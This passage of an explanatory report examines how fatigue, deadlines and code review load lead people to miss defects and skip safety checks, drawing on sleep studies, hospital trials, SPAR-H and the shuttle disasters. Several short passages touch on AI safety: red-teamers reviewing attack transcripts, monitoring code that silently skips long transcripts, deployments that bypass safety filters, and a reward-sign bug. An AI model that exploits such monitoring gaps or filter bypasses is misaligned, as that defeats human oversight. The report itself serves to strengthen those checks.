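The halving is a large effect that chance alone is unlikely to explain, but with so few students the true effect could be much smaller or larger. The students also chose whether to stay up, because the researchers could neither pay them nor require them to go without sleep. The two groups had similar grades and experience, which makes the comparison more credible, but students who volunteer for a sleepless night may differ from their classmates in other ways. Everyone also knew who had slept, so some tired students may have done badly partly because they expected to.

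The score is also limited as evidence about safety because it does not separate slow work from faulty work. A feature fails its check whether the student wrote it wrongly or never wrote it. Six of the sleepless students recorded no development activity, compared with one of the rested students. At an AI lab a missing feature would be obvious, and the main effect would be delay. A program that looks finished but contains a subtle defect is more dangerous, and the experiment did not measure such defects separately.

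Fucci and colleagues found that sleepless students made about 54% more edits to fix slips such as misnamed variables. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and programming tools catch many such slips before the code runs. The sleepless students also did less work overall and less often followed the course's method of writing tests first, but neither difference was statistically significant once the researchers corrected for testing several hypotheses.

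Professionals might do better than these students, who had worked as programmers for half a year on average, or they might do worse, because their software is more complicated than the Pig Latin task. The sleepless group started at 9 a.m., about the worst time of day for them, but engineers who work through the night to meet a morning launch would be in the same position.

### Sleep loss and changing one's mind

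Safety staff spend much of their time deciding whether new evidence should change their opinion of a model. Some of the most relevant experiments therefore test whether tired people notice that a strategy has stopped working.

In *Feedback Blunting* (2015), Whitney, Hinson and colleagues used feedback to teach people which numbers to respond to and which to ignore, then reversed the rule without warning. Washington State University's *Breakthrough study links sleep loss, decision disasters* reports that half of the 26 healthy adults in the study were kept awake for 62 hours. Rested people caught on to the reversal within 8 to 16 numbers, according to HealthManagement's *Sleep loss hinders decision making in high risk situations*. The sleepless group had trouble learning the original rule and more trouble adapting when it changed. Their bodies also reacted less to being right or wrong, as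 measured by tiny changes in sweating.

A follow-up experiment found the same muted response to feedback after 30.5 hours awake as after 62, according to *Sleep restriction increases reward sensitivity during sequential updating* (Lim, Bennett and Drummond, 2025). Nobody at an AI lab has reported working for 62 hours without sleep, but Parsa Tajik described a 36-hour shift at xAI.

Lim, Bennett and Drummond's own experiment is closer to an ordinary sprint. They had 36 healthy adults spend one week with nine hours a night in bed and another with five, in random order. After each week, participants played a game in which they repeatedly chose between two islands. One island paid out 70% of the time and the other 30%, and these odds occasionally swapped without notice. After the short nights, participants put more weight on recent wins and chose more randomly, but they picked the better island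 about as often as they did after the longer nights. The researchers warn against calling the effect harmless, because luck has a large influence on accuracy in such a game. The warning is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't show that the change does practical harm.

In a shorter experiment, Gerhardsson, Porada and colleagues limited 32 people to four hours of sleep a night for two nights (*Does insufficient sleep affect how you learn from reward or punishment?*, 2020). Lim and colleagues summarise the result as reduced sensitivity to bad outcomes. *Sleep deprivation alters utilization of negative feedback in risky decision-making* also found that sleep-deprived people made poorer use of negative feedback when taking risks. Chasing wins and discounting losses can lead to similar behaviour, so these results are more consistent than they first appear.

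Lim and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people on short sleep gave too little weight to new evidence and relied more on what they already believed. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safety team thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has some dangerous ability, then finds a transcript that is 20 times as likely to appear if the model has the ability as if it doesn't. The odds should rise from 1:9 to 20:9, a probability of 69%. If the team is tired and gives the transcript half its proper weight (on a logarithmic scale, so that it multiplies the odds by about 4.5 instead of 20), it arrives at 33% and is much more likely to let the launch go ahead.

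Tired people also find it harder to resist responding out of habit. *A meta-analytic investigation of the effect of sleep deprivation* combined experiments on 712 healthy people and found a moderate effect on tasks that require holding back a response. This could matter to an on-call engineer who is used to dismissing false alarms.

### Shorter shifts for doctors

Hospital trials are the best available evidence on whether shorter shifts reduce mistakes in real work. Landrigan and colleagues ran an early trial at a single hospital, published in 2004. *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (2020) reports ROSTERS, a later trial they led at several children's hospitals. FIRST, a trial among surgical residents, and iCOMPARE, a similar trial in internal medicine, came between the two. Both compared the standard limits on shifts with flexible rules that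 allowed longer ones.

| Trial | Schedules compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Landrigan and colleagues (2004) | Frequent shifts of 24 hours or more, against shorter day and night shifts | 36% more serious errors by interns on the long shifts |
| FIRST | Flexible rules, against standard limits | No change in deaths or serious complications |
| iCOMPARE | Flexible rules, against standard limits | No clear harm to patients |
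| ROSTERS (2020) | Shifts of 24 hours or more, against shifts of 16 hours or less | More serious errors on the shorter shifts, but not after adjustment for patients per doctor |

These results conflict less than they seem to. Landrigan's teams counted doctors' errors, while FIRST measured deaths and serious complications, which are rarer and depend on many other people. *ICU Resident Shift Length and Effect on Patient Safety* (Wolfe, 2020) reasonably treats the evidence as mixed. But long shifts could cause more errors without more deaths if nurses, pharmacists and senior doctors catch most of them. This offers an AI lab some reassurance only if its own later checks work as well and the people running them are less tired.

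FIRST and iCOMPARE also changed the length of shifts more than the total hours worked. Both kept the American limit of 80 hours a week, averaged over four weeks, so they are weak evidence about sprints of 90 hours a week. They are somewhat better evidence that an occasional long shift can be safe when the rest of the month is lighter.

ROSTERS is the most instructive of the four for anyone who wants to shorten working hours. Doctors made 1,723 serious errors on the shorter shifts and 1,268 on the longer ones, according to Physician's Weekly. That is 36% more errors on the shorter shifts, even though the doctors working them had slept more. The 2004 trial also found a 36% difference, but in the opposite direction. HealthDay's *Serious Resident Errors Increase When Extended ICU Shifts Are Cut* (2020) reports that the difference in ROSTERS disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the number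 of patients per doctor. 2 Minute Medicine describes a study of 312 residents at several sites in which those on the experimental schedule made fewer serious errors after a similar adjustment.

The adjustment supports a plausible explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers randomised the schedules, not the number of patients per doctor. Landrigan told Brigham and Women's Hospital that they "didn't set out to look at workload". Hospitals with more patients per doctor may also have differed in other ways.

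Still, the explanation is easy to apply elsewhere. Suppose six evaluators each work 80 hours a week, or 480 hours in total. If their company cuts the week to 50 hours and changes nothing else, they have 300 hours for the same tests and must do 60% more in each hour. To keep the hourly pace unchanged, the company would have to hire four more evaluators, drop more than a third of the tests or postpone the launch. The shortfall would be smaller if people get less done per hour in an 80-hour week, but it probably wouldn't disappear.

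### Willpower and hungry judges

Two other findings often cited in discussions of tired decision-makers deserve much less weight. One is "ego depletion", the theory that self-control draws on a limited supply that runs down with use. In the classic experiments, people who had just resisted a temptation gave up sooner on the next demanding task. If the theory is right, a day of difficult decisions would leave a manager less able to resist pressure to launch. But a replication published in 2016, in which more than 20 laboratories ran the same experiment, found an effect close to zero. Some psychologists still defend the theory and blame the task that the laboratories used. Until they can produce the effect reliably, the theory is a poor basis for deciding how to run a safety team.

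The other finding comes from a 2011 study of Israeli parole hearings. Judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end, and the rate went back up after a meal break. This appears to support holding release meetings after lunch, but critics pointed out that the cases were not heard in random order. Prisoners without lawyers, who usually do worse, tended to appear just before the breaks. Judges might also have avoided starting long cases when a break was near, and cases that end in parole take longer. The size of the effect is another reason for doubt, since if hunger impaired judgement that much, the results would be obvious in every workplace before lunch.

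Neither dispute weakens the sleep research. The vigilance test has produced similar results in many laboratories for decades, and it measures responses directly, without relying on a theory of willpower.

### Dull tasks and interesting ones

People who enjoy long hours at AI labs can reasonably point to evidence that a night or two without sleep harms reasoning much less than attention. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Short-Term Sleep Deprivation on Cognitive Variables*, Lim and Dinges combined 70 articles, with 1,533 participants in total, on the effects of staying awake for 24 to 48 hours. They measured each effect in standard deviations, which show how much people's scores normally vary. Sleep loss increased lapses in simple attention tasks by 0.76 standard deviations and reduced accuracy in working memory tasks by 0.56. Accuracy in reasoning fell by only 0.13, which was not statistically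 significant. If scores follow a bell curve, the average sleep-deprived person had more lapses than about 78% of rested people and reasoned less accurately than about 55% of them.

One explanation is that interesting tasks hold people's attention, while dull ones require a constant effort that tired people can't sustain. French-Owen was building a product he cared about, so lost sleep may have hurt his work much less than it would have hurt his score on a button-pressing test. Early sleep researchers also thought that novelty and motivation helped people do well on demanding tests after a night without sleep.

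This argument has limits. Lim and Dinges had relatively few results on reasoning, and they left out studies of decision-making because the methods varied too much to combine. Their reassuring figure therefore does not cover the kind of judgement an evaluator makes about a model. *Temporary amnesia from sleep loss* reports that sleep loss has little effect on logical reasoning but impairs people's use of the results of past choices. Hard tasks are not necessarily resistant to fatigue, either. In *Effects of Partial and Acute Total Sleep Deprivation on Performance*, short nights harmed sustained attention more than working memory, but performance held up no better on harder versions of the memory task than on easy ones.

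Sleep loss may also reduce the motivation that is supposed to compensate for it. Lim and colleagues cite an experiment in which people on short sleep became less willing to make a mental effort for a reward, even though they could still do the work. Staff with a launch to celebrate and a lot of stock may be more willing than volunteers playing for small prizes. No experiment has tested whether enthusiasm like Tajik's or Kuncoro's protects code quality.

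Safety work includes both kinds of task. Inventing a new way to trick a model is absorbing, but reading hundreds of transcripts to see whether it worked is closer to the vigilance test. A tired red-teamer might come up with a clever attack at midnight, then go through the logs the next morning and miss the one transcript in which it succeeded.

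## How deadlines lead people to skip checks

Time pressure does harm even without fatigue, because people in a hurry decide on less evidence and skip whole steps. A well-rested red-teamer with an hour to read 300 transcripts could still miss an important one.

### Speed and accuracy

The speed-accuracy trade-off appears even in ants and bumblebees, according to *Time Pressure in Software Engineering*, a review by Miikka Kuutila and colleagues. The usual explanation is that each further look at a problem adds evidence, and a deadline makes people stop looking sooner.

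Suppose, with invented figures, that an evaluator repeats an ambiguous test and goes with the majority of the results. Each run independently points to the right answer 70% of the time. She will be right 90% of the time after nine runs, 84% after five and 70% after one. Going from nine runs to five lowers her accuracy by 6 percentage points, while going from five to one lowers it by 14, although both save four runs. The first cut to a testing schedule can therefore seem almost harmless, and a manager who saw no problems after it may expect the next cut to do as little harm.

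Time pressure also changes what people look at. The review describes an experiment in which people chose software to buy. Those under time pressure concentrated on general topics, while those with more time studied the details. The hurried group also felt less confident and was more eager to postpone the decision. People searched for information best when they were short of time but had to justify their choice in writing. This result is a modest argument for the written safety cases that OpenAI has proposed.

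### Why checks are easy to drop

*The ETTO Principle* (Hollnagel, 2013) describes an efficiency-thoroughness trade-off, in which people and organisations always have to divide their time and effort between preparing for a task and doing it. They tend to favour thoroughness when safety matters most and efficiency when output does. Cutting corners is therefore a normal part of work, and it usually causes no trouble.

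When a deadline forces people to drop work, they will probably drop checks before features. Users notice a missing feature the first time they try to use it, but nobody notices a missing check unless there was a defect for it to find, and even then the defect may stay hidden for months. An engineer who has to save a day will therefore usually get into less trouble by skipping a check than by leaving out a feature.

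Evidence from software companies fits this guess. Kuutila and colleagues describe a simulation that two researchers built from interviews, in which developers under time pressure work harder but also omit requirements, code reviews, documentation and unit tests (automated tests of small pieces of a program). At one telecommunications company, investigators attributed 40% of defects to time pressure. The share was 70% for defects in how the program did its work, but only 17% for missing or wrong functions, which are easier to notice. Investigators may be too quick to blame deadlines, but it isn't obvious why they would do so more for one kind of defect than for another.

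### A worked example from nuclear power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a method called SPAR-H to estimate how often people at nuclear power plants will make mistakes. The analyst starts with a basic error rate, 1 in 100 for diagnosing a problem and 1 in 1,000 for carrying out an action, and multiplies it by a number for each condition that makes the work harder or easier.

Suppose an evaluator has to decide whether a strange test result comes from a broken tool or from a dangerous ability. This is a diagnosis, so the basic rate is 0.01. SPAR-H multiplies it by 10 if she has barely adequate time, by 2 if she is under high stress and by 5 if her fitness for work is degraded, for example by fatigue. Together these make 100. Simple multiplication would give an error probability of 1, or certain failure, so the method applies a correction when three or more conditions are unfavourable:

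HEP = (0.01 × 100) / (0.01 × 99 + 1) = 1 / 1.99 ≈ 0.5

HEP stands for human error probability. The correction amounts to multiplying the odds of an error instead of its probability, so a multiplier of 100 turns odds of 1:99 into 100:99, or about even.

| Conditions | Combined multiplier | Estimated chance of a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Extra time | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| Normal conditions | 1 | 1% |
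| Degraded fitness only | 5 | 5% |
| Barely adequate time only | 10 | 10% |
| Barely adequate time and high stress | 20 | 20% |
| Barely adequate time, high stress and degraded fitness | 100 | 50% |

By these estimates, a rested evaluator with barely enough time is twice as likely to get the diagnosis wrong as a tired one with plenty. But the estimates have a shaky basis. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) traces the time multipliers to a 1983 handbook on nuclear operators, which estimated that a control-room crew would misdiagnose an abnormal event 10% of the time with 20 minutes, 1% with 30 minutes and 0.1% with an hour. The developers of SPAR-H used their own judgement to match the handbook's tasks to their categories.

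The multipliers for fitness were based on even less evidence. The 1995 version of the method multiplied the error rate by 25 for anyone unfit for work, which was a deliberately cautious guess. A 1999 revision added a category for degraded fitness with a multiplier of 5, slightly higher than the value in another method.

Multiplying the numbers is also questionable. Boring and Blackman acknowledge that the conditions may overlap and may not combine this way. A tight deadline is stressful, so the example probably counts some of the same harm twice. A newer method from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission treats time pressure and stress as a single factor and mental fatigue as another. The commission has since paid Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to examine the technical basis for how the newer method adjusts error rates.

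The 50% figure therefore illustrates how bad conditions might compound, and nobody has measured anything like it at an AI lab. An evaluator usually has days rather than minutes, and can ask a colleague or rerun the test. A more reasonable lesson to take from SPAR-H is its developers' view that time matters at least as much as fitness.

### Deadlines in software projects

Software researchers have measured how time pressure affects quality. Of the 102 papers in the review, nine that measured outcomes found lower quality under time pressure, and three found higher quality. In two of those three, chance could easily explain the effect. The third, a study of 66 projects by Ning Nan and Donald Harter, found that projects with tighter budgets had fewer defects relative to program size. But this was only a simple correlation, and tighter schedules on the same projects were associated with more defects.

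A count of nine to three weights weak and strong studies equally, and some of the nine were weak. Still, the pattern is plausible. Most studies also found that people worked faster under time pressure, and Kuutila and colleagues suspect that quality falls simply because people spend less time on the work.

One experiment on manual software testing suggests a way to limit the harm from time pressure. Testers under time pressure found fewer defects each but more per hour. The experimenters calculated that by combining the results of several hurried testers who worked separately, a company could find about the same number of defects with 59% less effort, or 71% more defects with the same effort. Sorting out duplicate reports would take up some of the effort saved. If this holds for testing AI models, a lab with little time to test should assign more testers and have them work separately at first.

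Extra people help less when the work is hard to divide or speed up. In an experiment on writing database queries, people under time pressure wrote fewer correct queries and didn't work any faster. The researchers concluded that the participants had no good way to speed up.

*Impact of Budget and Schedule Pressure on Software Development Cycle Time* (Nan and Harter, 2009) tested many managers' belief that moderate pressure helps and only heavy pressure hurts. As budgets got tighter, projects took less time and effort up to a point and then more, but time and effort kept falling as schedules got tighter. The paper is often cited in support of the belief, though it found the expected pattern only for budget pressure. An earlier paper, *The Impact of Schedule Pressure on Software Development* (Nan, Harter and Thomas, 2003), did find that pattern for schedule pressure, but found no significant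 effect on quality.

These results are mainly about speed and cost. Even if moderate deadlines help teams finish sooner, they may not make software safer, because a deadline that is ideal for finishing a product may leave too little time to check it.

Some evidence also counts against the view that deadlines silence people. The review cites an experiment in which people under time pressure were more willing to report bad news and felt more responsible for doing so. In another, they were less willing to continue a troubled project. But people can probably be candid more easily in an experiment than in a company where bad news could stop a colleague's launch. A 19-month study of an internet start-up found that its managers created a sense of emergency to speed up decisions. This helped the company grow at first, but the managers later ignored valid objections because deciding quickly had become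 more important than deciding well, and the company went bankrupt.

### Hidden shortcuts

Sometimes developers know that a shortcut is dangerous and take it anyway. INFORMS's *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001) describes a team that was running late on software for a new factory. The developers took a shortcut that they knew would eventually crash the system, by which time their own role would be less obvious. They met the deadline, but the software failed a few months later, and the shutdown cost more than a delay would have.

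*The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* (Austin, 2001) uses game theory to explain why developers take shortcuts under deadlines. It assumes that developers care about quality but also fear for their careers if they miss a deadline, and that managers can't see the shortcuts. In the model, two developers each receive a deadline that may be unrealistic. A developer with an unrealistic deadline can either admit that she is late or secretly take a shortcut. Admitting it hurts her career only if her colleague appears to be on time. A shortcut harms the company's reputation, which hurts both developers.

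In an experiment reported in *Impact of time pressure on software quality* (Basten, Müller and colleagues, 2021), a developer lost 4 points for looking bad beside a colleague, and a single shortcut made each developer lose 2. If the colleague is honest and 20% of deadlines are unrealistic, a developer who admits a delay has an 80% chance of looking bad. Her expected loss is 3.2 points, so she does better by taking the shortcut. If 75% of deadlines are unrealistic, her chance of looking bad falls to 25% and her expected loss to 1 point, which is less than she would lose by taking the shortcut. The expected losses are equal when 50% of deadlines are unrealistic.

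This leads to Austin's surprising conclusion that managers can eliminate shortcuts by setting more aggressive deadlines, because developers aren't ashamed to admit they are late when almost everyone else is too. But this result isn't guaranteed in the model. However common unrealistic deadlines are, a developer who expects her colleague to take shortcuts is still better off taking them too, so the two have to trust each other to reach the better outcome, in which neither does.

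Basten and colleagues tested the prediction on students at a German university. In one experiment, 48 students made abstract choices for money, and in another, students did real programming tasks. The students took fewer shortcuts when unrealistic deadlines were very common, but the share of such deadlines had to be higher than the theory predicted. The students had little at stake compared with an engineer whose bonus depends on a launch.

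The model also leaves out fatigue. Staff who keep trying to meet impossible deadlines will lose sleep even if nobody blames them for being late. Austin also recommends planning with generous completion estimates and treating the tighter internal dates as stretch goals that people often miss. This seems safer for an AI lab, but it can't work if the company has already announced the stretch goal as the launch date.

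### Challenger

Two space shuttle disasters show how schedule pressure can undermine a series of checks. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and its crew of seven died. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of a booster rocket, and hot gas escaped through one of the joints. NASA had flown nine shuttle missions in 1985, was aiming for 24 a year, and had already postponed this launch several times.

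The night before the space shuttle Challenger launched, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's boosters, warned that the cold could cause a disaster. *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, recounts that Thiokol executives and Marshall managers rejected calls for a delay. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, the people who made the final decision didn't know that Thiokol had at first advised in writing against launching below 53°F (12°C), or that its engineers still objected after their management changed its position. The commission thought they would have been highly unlikely to launch if they had known all the facts.

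Lost sleep may have made things worse. In an appendix, the Rogers Commission's staff reconstructed the previous five days of the managers who took part in that night's teleconference. Because of a launch attempt that NASA called off on 27 January, some key managers had slept very little the night before or had been up since very early that morning. The staff wrote that this lack of sleep may have contributed significantly to the atmosphere of the meeting. The commission itself avoided any specific conclusion about how it affected the managers' judgement. The appendix is therefore better evidence that a slipping schedule deprives people of sleep than that tiredness led to the decision.

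Investigators also examined 41,105 weekly timecards of contract workers at the launch site. One team leader had worked 60, 96.5, 94 and 80.8 hours in four successive weeks, which is comparable to the longest sprints AI staff have described. Workers needed a manager's approval for more than 20 hours of overtime in a week, but those at the two contractors exceeded that limit almost 3,000 times in a few months. A Lockheed manager said that the overtime was usually voluntary. Despite these hours, the commission concluded that the technicians' work at the launch site was not a factor in the accident.

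Fatigue is easier to connect to a near miss three weeks earlier. On 6 January 1986, about five minutes before the planned launch of another shuttle, operators misread an error message and pressed "Continue", which drained 18,000 pounds of liquid oxygen from the tank. They had been at their consoles for 11 hours, on the third of a series of 12-hour night shifts. Nobody realised what had happened until an engine temperature fell below its limit and stopped the countdown 31 seconds before lift-off. In an internal report, Lockheed named fatigue as a major cause, alongside a poorly designed display, inadequate training, poor communication and too few staff. The temperature limit stopped the launch because it didn't depend on the operators noticing their mistake. A manager later said the consequences could have been serious if the team had waived it.

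### Columbia and the normalization of deviance

Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing another crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. At the time, NASA was working towards a fixed date of 19 February 2004 for launching a section that would complete the core of the International Space Station. Headquarters gave managers a screen saver that counted down to that date.

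The date left little room to stop and investigate problems. In October 2002, foam from another shuttle's tank had hit one of its boosters. Managers could have classified this as an anomaly to resolve before flying again, but they asked for a study due after the next two launches, the second of which was Columbia's. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers wanted images of the damaged wing, but managers did not pursue them. The accident board thought the fixed date may well have influenced how managers handled both foam strikes.

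The sociologist Diane Vaughan had already named this sort of drift the normalization of deviance, a gradual process in which people come to accept departures from their own standards because earlier ones did no harm. NASA came to treat damage to the O-rings, which the design did not allow for, as an acceptable risk after several shuttles had returned safely with it. It later came to see foam strikes, similarly, as a maintenance problem.

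Vaughan had studied corporate misconduct and expected to find it at NASA, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. After working through the commission's evidence and 160 interviews, she concluded instead that the managers had largely followed the rules and had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Over years, schedule pressure had shaped what they regarded as normal. This problem is harder to catch than Austin's hidden shortcuts because people don't think they are skipping anything.

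A run of successes can be misleading. Space shuttles had flown 24 times without losing a crew before Challenger's last flight. Even with a 4% risk of disaster on every flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would have been 38% (0.96²⁴). An AI lab that shortens its model tests for a few launches and sees no harm has even less reason to feel reassured.

### Accidents chosen after the fact

One objection to these cases is that people chose them because they ended in disaster. NASA was nearly always under pressure to launch, and 87 shuttle missions returned safely between Challenger and Columbia. If, say, 90% of flights were under schedule pressure and the pressure had no effect on safety, there would still be an 81% chance that both accidents happened on flights under pressure. "Deviance" is also easier to recognise afterwards. Engineers on any complicated project accept many small departures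 from the plan, most of which never matter.

Success stories can mislead in the same way. The ground crew that brought Apollo 13 home in 1970 worked exceptionally well under extreme time pressure, but that doesn't prove that emergencies improve engineering, just as Challenger doesn't prove that deadlines ruin it.

The objection is right that two disasters can't show how often deadlines cause accidents. It has less force against the investigators' account of how warnings failed to reach the people who needed them, because that account rests on documents and testimony about what each person knew. It also doesn't apply to the software experiments, because the researchers set the time limits before they knew the results. An AI company could find out how often deadlines weaken its own checks by recording every test that staff shorten, postpone or waive, including those before launches that go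 well.

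## Code review speed, reviewer load and missed defects

Hurried developers sometimes skip code review, and overloaded reviewers can approve changes they have barely read. Researchers have measured reviews at software companies and open-source projects since the 1970s, and their results show fairly clearly which conditions lead reviewers to miss defects. The results are less useful for estimating how many defects reviewers miss at AI labs, which publish little about their own reviews.

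### How a review works

A programmer proposes changes to a piece of software by submitting a pull request. The programmer or an automated tool picks one or more reviewers, who read the changed lines and comment on them. The programmer revises the code in response, and this repeats until the reviewers accept or reject the change. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as a lightweight replacement for older inspections, which involved formal meetings.

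Organisations differ in how strictly they review code. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, requires at least one reviewer for every change (Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues, 2015, *Investigating Code Review Quality*). It advises reviewers to approve a change if they believe it does no harm and it comes with suitable tests. Changes to the core of the browser also need a "super review" from one of about 30 senior developers.

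Harmful code changes can be hard to spot at an AI lab. In 2019, OpenAI researchers reported that they had accidentally flipped the sign of the reward while reorganising their training code, so training pushed a text-writing model towards whatever human raters liked least. The raters had been told to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

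If a change to monitoring code makes a detector skip very long transcripts to save memory, staff will see fewer alerts and may conclude that the model is behaving better. Deployment code controls which model users reach and which filters apply to it, so a mistake there could send a small share of users to a version without its safety filter. Review offers no protection if staff bypass it, as someone at xAI did in 2025 when changing Grok's instructions.

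Other defects are hard to overlook because they cause crashes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer asked Claude, the company's AI model, to investigate, and within about two hours it traced the crashes to an obscure debugging setting. A missed defect of that kind wastes time and money, but it rarely reaches users because engineers investigate the crashes.

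### How fast reviewers can read

The Fagan inspection, a formal review method IBM developed in the 1970s, made it hard for reviewers to skim. Several people prepared separately and then went through the code together under a moderator. In an early comparison by the method's inventor, inspected code had 38% fewer errors per thousand lines than code reviewed in a less formal walk-through. Net coding productivity was 23% higher in the inspection sample, so the meetings apparently saved more time than they took. Most modern reviews have no meeting or compulsory checklist, and each reviewer decides how closely to read.

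The most quoted figures on reviewers' reading speed come from a study at Cisco Systems, where 50 developers carried out 2,500 reviews over ten months. Jason Cohen, the founder of Smart Bear Software, told Dr. Dobb's that he ran the study with his company's own review tool. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* reports his advice to limit a review to 200 lines, or 400 at the very most, and to read fewer than 500 lines an hour. Mike Conley's summary of the study on his website adds that reviewers who read fewer than 400 lines an hour were better than average at finding defects, and that effectiveness dropped sharply after about an hour.

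A company that sells a tool for quick, lightweight reviews has an interest in showing that small reviews work. A more serious problem is that finding defects takes time, which lowers the reviewer's measured speed. A reviewer who reads 300 lines of clean code in half an hour has a recorded speed of 600 lines an hour. If the 300 lines instead contain six defects, and she spends five minutes writing up each one, the review takes an hour and her recorded speed falls to 300. She read equally carefully both times, but a chart of speed against defects would seem to show that she found more because she slowed down.

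Large reviews are hard to interpret for a similar reason. A change of many thousands of lines may be a well-tested library copied into the project, so finding few defects per line doesn't prove that the reviewer got bored. Kononenko and colleagues removed the largest 5% of Mozilla's changes from their data partly because of such imports, one of which was about 1.1 million lines long.

*The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) offers better evidence because it controls for differences between developers. Its data come from the Personal Software Process, a training method in which developers log the time they spend on each step and the defects they find. Reading speed still significantly affected how many defects a review removed. At 200 lines an hour or less, developers caught nearly two-thirds of the defects in their designs and more than half of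 those in their code.

These developers were checking their own work, and people may be better at spotting defects in a colleague's code. Even so, reviewers working at a careful pace could miss almost half of the defects. The exact speed limits are doubtful, but it seems safe to conclude that reviewers who read much faster than 400 lines an hour will usually miss more.

### Reviewer load and expertise

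*An empirical study of the impact of modern code review practices*, by McIntosh and colleagues, examined Qt, VTK and ITK, three open-source projects. Components had more defects after release when fewer of their changes had been reviewed, when reviewers took less part in the discussion, and when reviewers knew less about the code. An earlier analysis by the same team estimated that low review coverage was associated with up to two additional defects per component, and low participation with up to five. A lab's assurance that a person reviews every change is therefore weak evidence that review catches defects, unless the lab can also show that the reviewers engage with the code.

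Kononenko and colleagues tested more directly whether busy reviewers miss more bugs. They examined 28,127 reviews of changes that Mozilla accepted in 2013, and counted a review as having missed a bug if a later fix altered lines last changed in the reviewed code. By this measure, 54% of reviews missed a bug. The true share is probably lower, because Mozilla's records did not separate bug fixes from new features, so an ordinary improvement could be counted as a fix for a missed bug.

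Reviewers with more requests waiting missed more bugs, both in Mozilla as a whole and in each of the three large modules studied separately. Queues can grow much faster than the number of incoming requests. In a standard mathematical model, where requests arrive at random and take varying amounts of time, a reviewer has an average of ρ/(1 − ρ) requests on hand, where ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy. That average is 4 for a reviewer who is busy 80% of the time and 19 for one who is busy 95% of the time. Going from 80% to 95% takes only a 19% increase in incoming requests, which could easily happen in the weeks before a launch, and it makes the queue almost five times as long.

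In the Mozilla results, an increase from 4 waiting requests to 19 modestly raises the chance of missing a bug, by about 2.4 percentage points overall and about 6 points in Firefox for Android (if the researchers used natural logarithms, as is usual). Lengthening a change from 34 lines, the median, to 340 raises the chance by about 23 points. This is partly because a longer change has more places for a bug, but the comparison suggests that a lab would do better to limit the size of each change than to worry only about the length of each queue.

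These figures can't establish that long queues cause missed bugs. Reviewers with the longest queues may also get the most difficult code, and all the model's factors together explained only about 13% of the variation. In Firefox for Android, reviewers did worse on the highest-priority changes, as one would expect if staff rushed urgent fixes, but the same pattern did not appear across Mozilla.

More experienced reviewers missed fewer bugs, and fewer bugs were missed when more developers joined the discussion. Experienced reviewers and broad discussion are both likely to be scarce in a sprint. Mozilla lets reviewers who are too busy pass a request to somebody else, which is sensible if that person knows the code. *Revisiting Code Ownership and Its Relationship with Software Quality*, an analysis of six releases of Qt and OpenStack, found a strong positive relationship between the share of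 reviewers without expertise and the likelihood of defects after release. A lab that brings in engineers from other teams to clear its review queue could therefore get faster reviews but more defects.

### Why reviewers miss rare faults

Most defects that reviewers find are not dangerous. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius classified 388 defects from industrial reviews and 371 from student reviews. Three-quarters did not affect the software's visible behavior, and fixing them mainly made the code easier to understand or change. Reviewers therefore get much more practice at spotting confusing names and tangled structure than at spotting faults that make a program work incorrectly. Faults that disable a safeguard are presumably rarer still.

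People are more likely to miss things they rarely find. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. People who rarely find a target tend to stop looking sooner, and they may want stronger evidence before they report one.

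People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, but the total number of misses does not go up. Among 1,000 pictures, a 7% miss rate on 500 tools means 35 missed tools, while a 30% miss rate on 10 tools means 3. The higher miss rate matters when a single miss would do serious harm. Knowing that faults in its reward code are rare does little to help a company about to start a large training run if its reviewers are four times as likely to overlook the one that is there.

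Wolfe's search task is only loosely comparable to code review. His volunteers knew what a tool looked like and searched each picture for a few seconds, whereas code reviewers have to work out what a program does and may not know what kind of fault to expect. A later experiment also found that people missed far fewer rare targets when they could take back a hasty answer, which suggests that some of the original misses were slips of the finger. Code reviewers can usually withdraw an approval before the change takes effect. They also frequently find small problems, which may keep them alert but could equally make them feel they have done their job after finding a few.

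Airports address the low-prevalence effect by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-rays that security staff examine. Planting defects in code could help reviewers in the same way, because they would find serious faults more often. A company would need a reliable way to remove the planted defects before the code ran, and they would add to the review queue in a busy week.

### More code than anyone can read

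AI models now write much of the code that reviewers at AI companies check. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, reports figures from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October to list its shares. Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In the three months to the end of September, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024.

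The growth is hard to interpret precisely. Anthropic had reported an eightfold increase for the second quarter of 2026, and a jump from 8 to 45 times in one quarter is surprising. The two figures may not measure the same thing, because the earlier one counted code that engineers had merged, while the filing, as Montoro points out, does not define a contribution. Anthropic also calls lines of code an imperfect measure and says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code is probably for experiments that staff run once and throw away, and such code needs less review.

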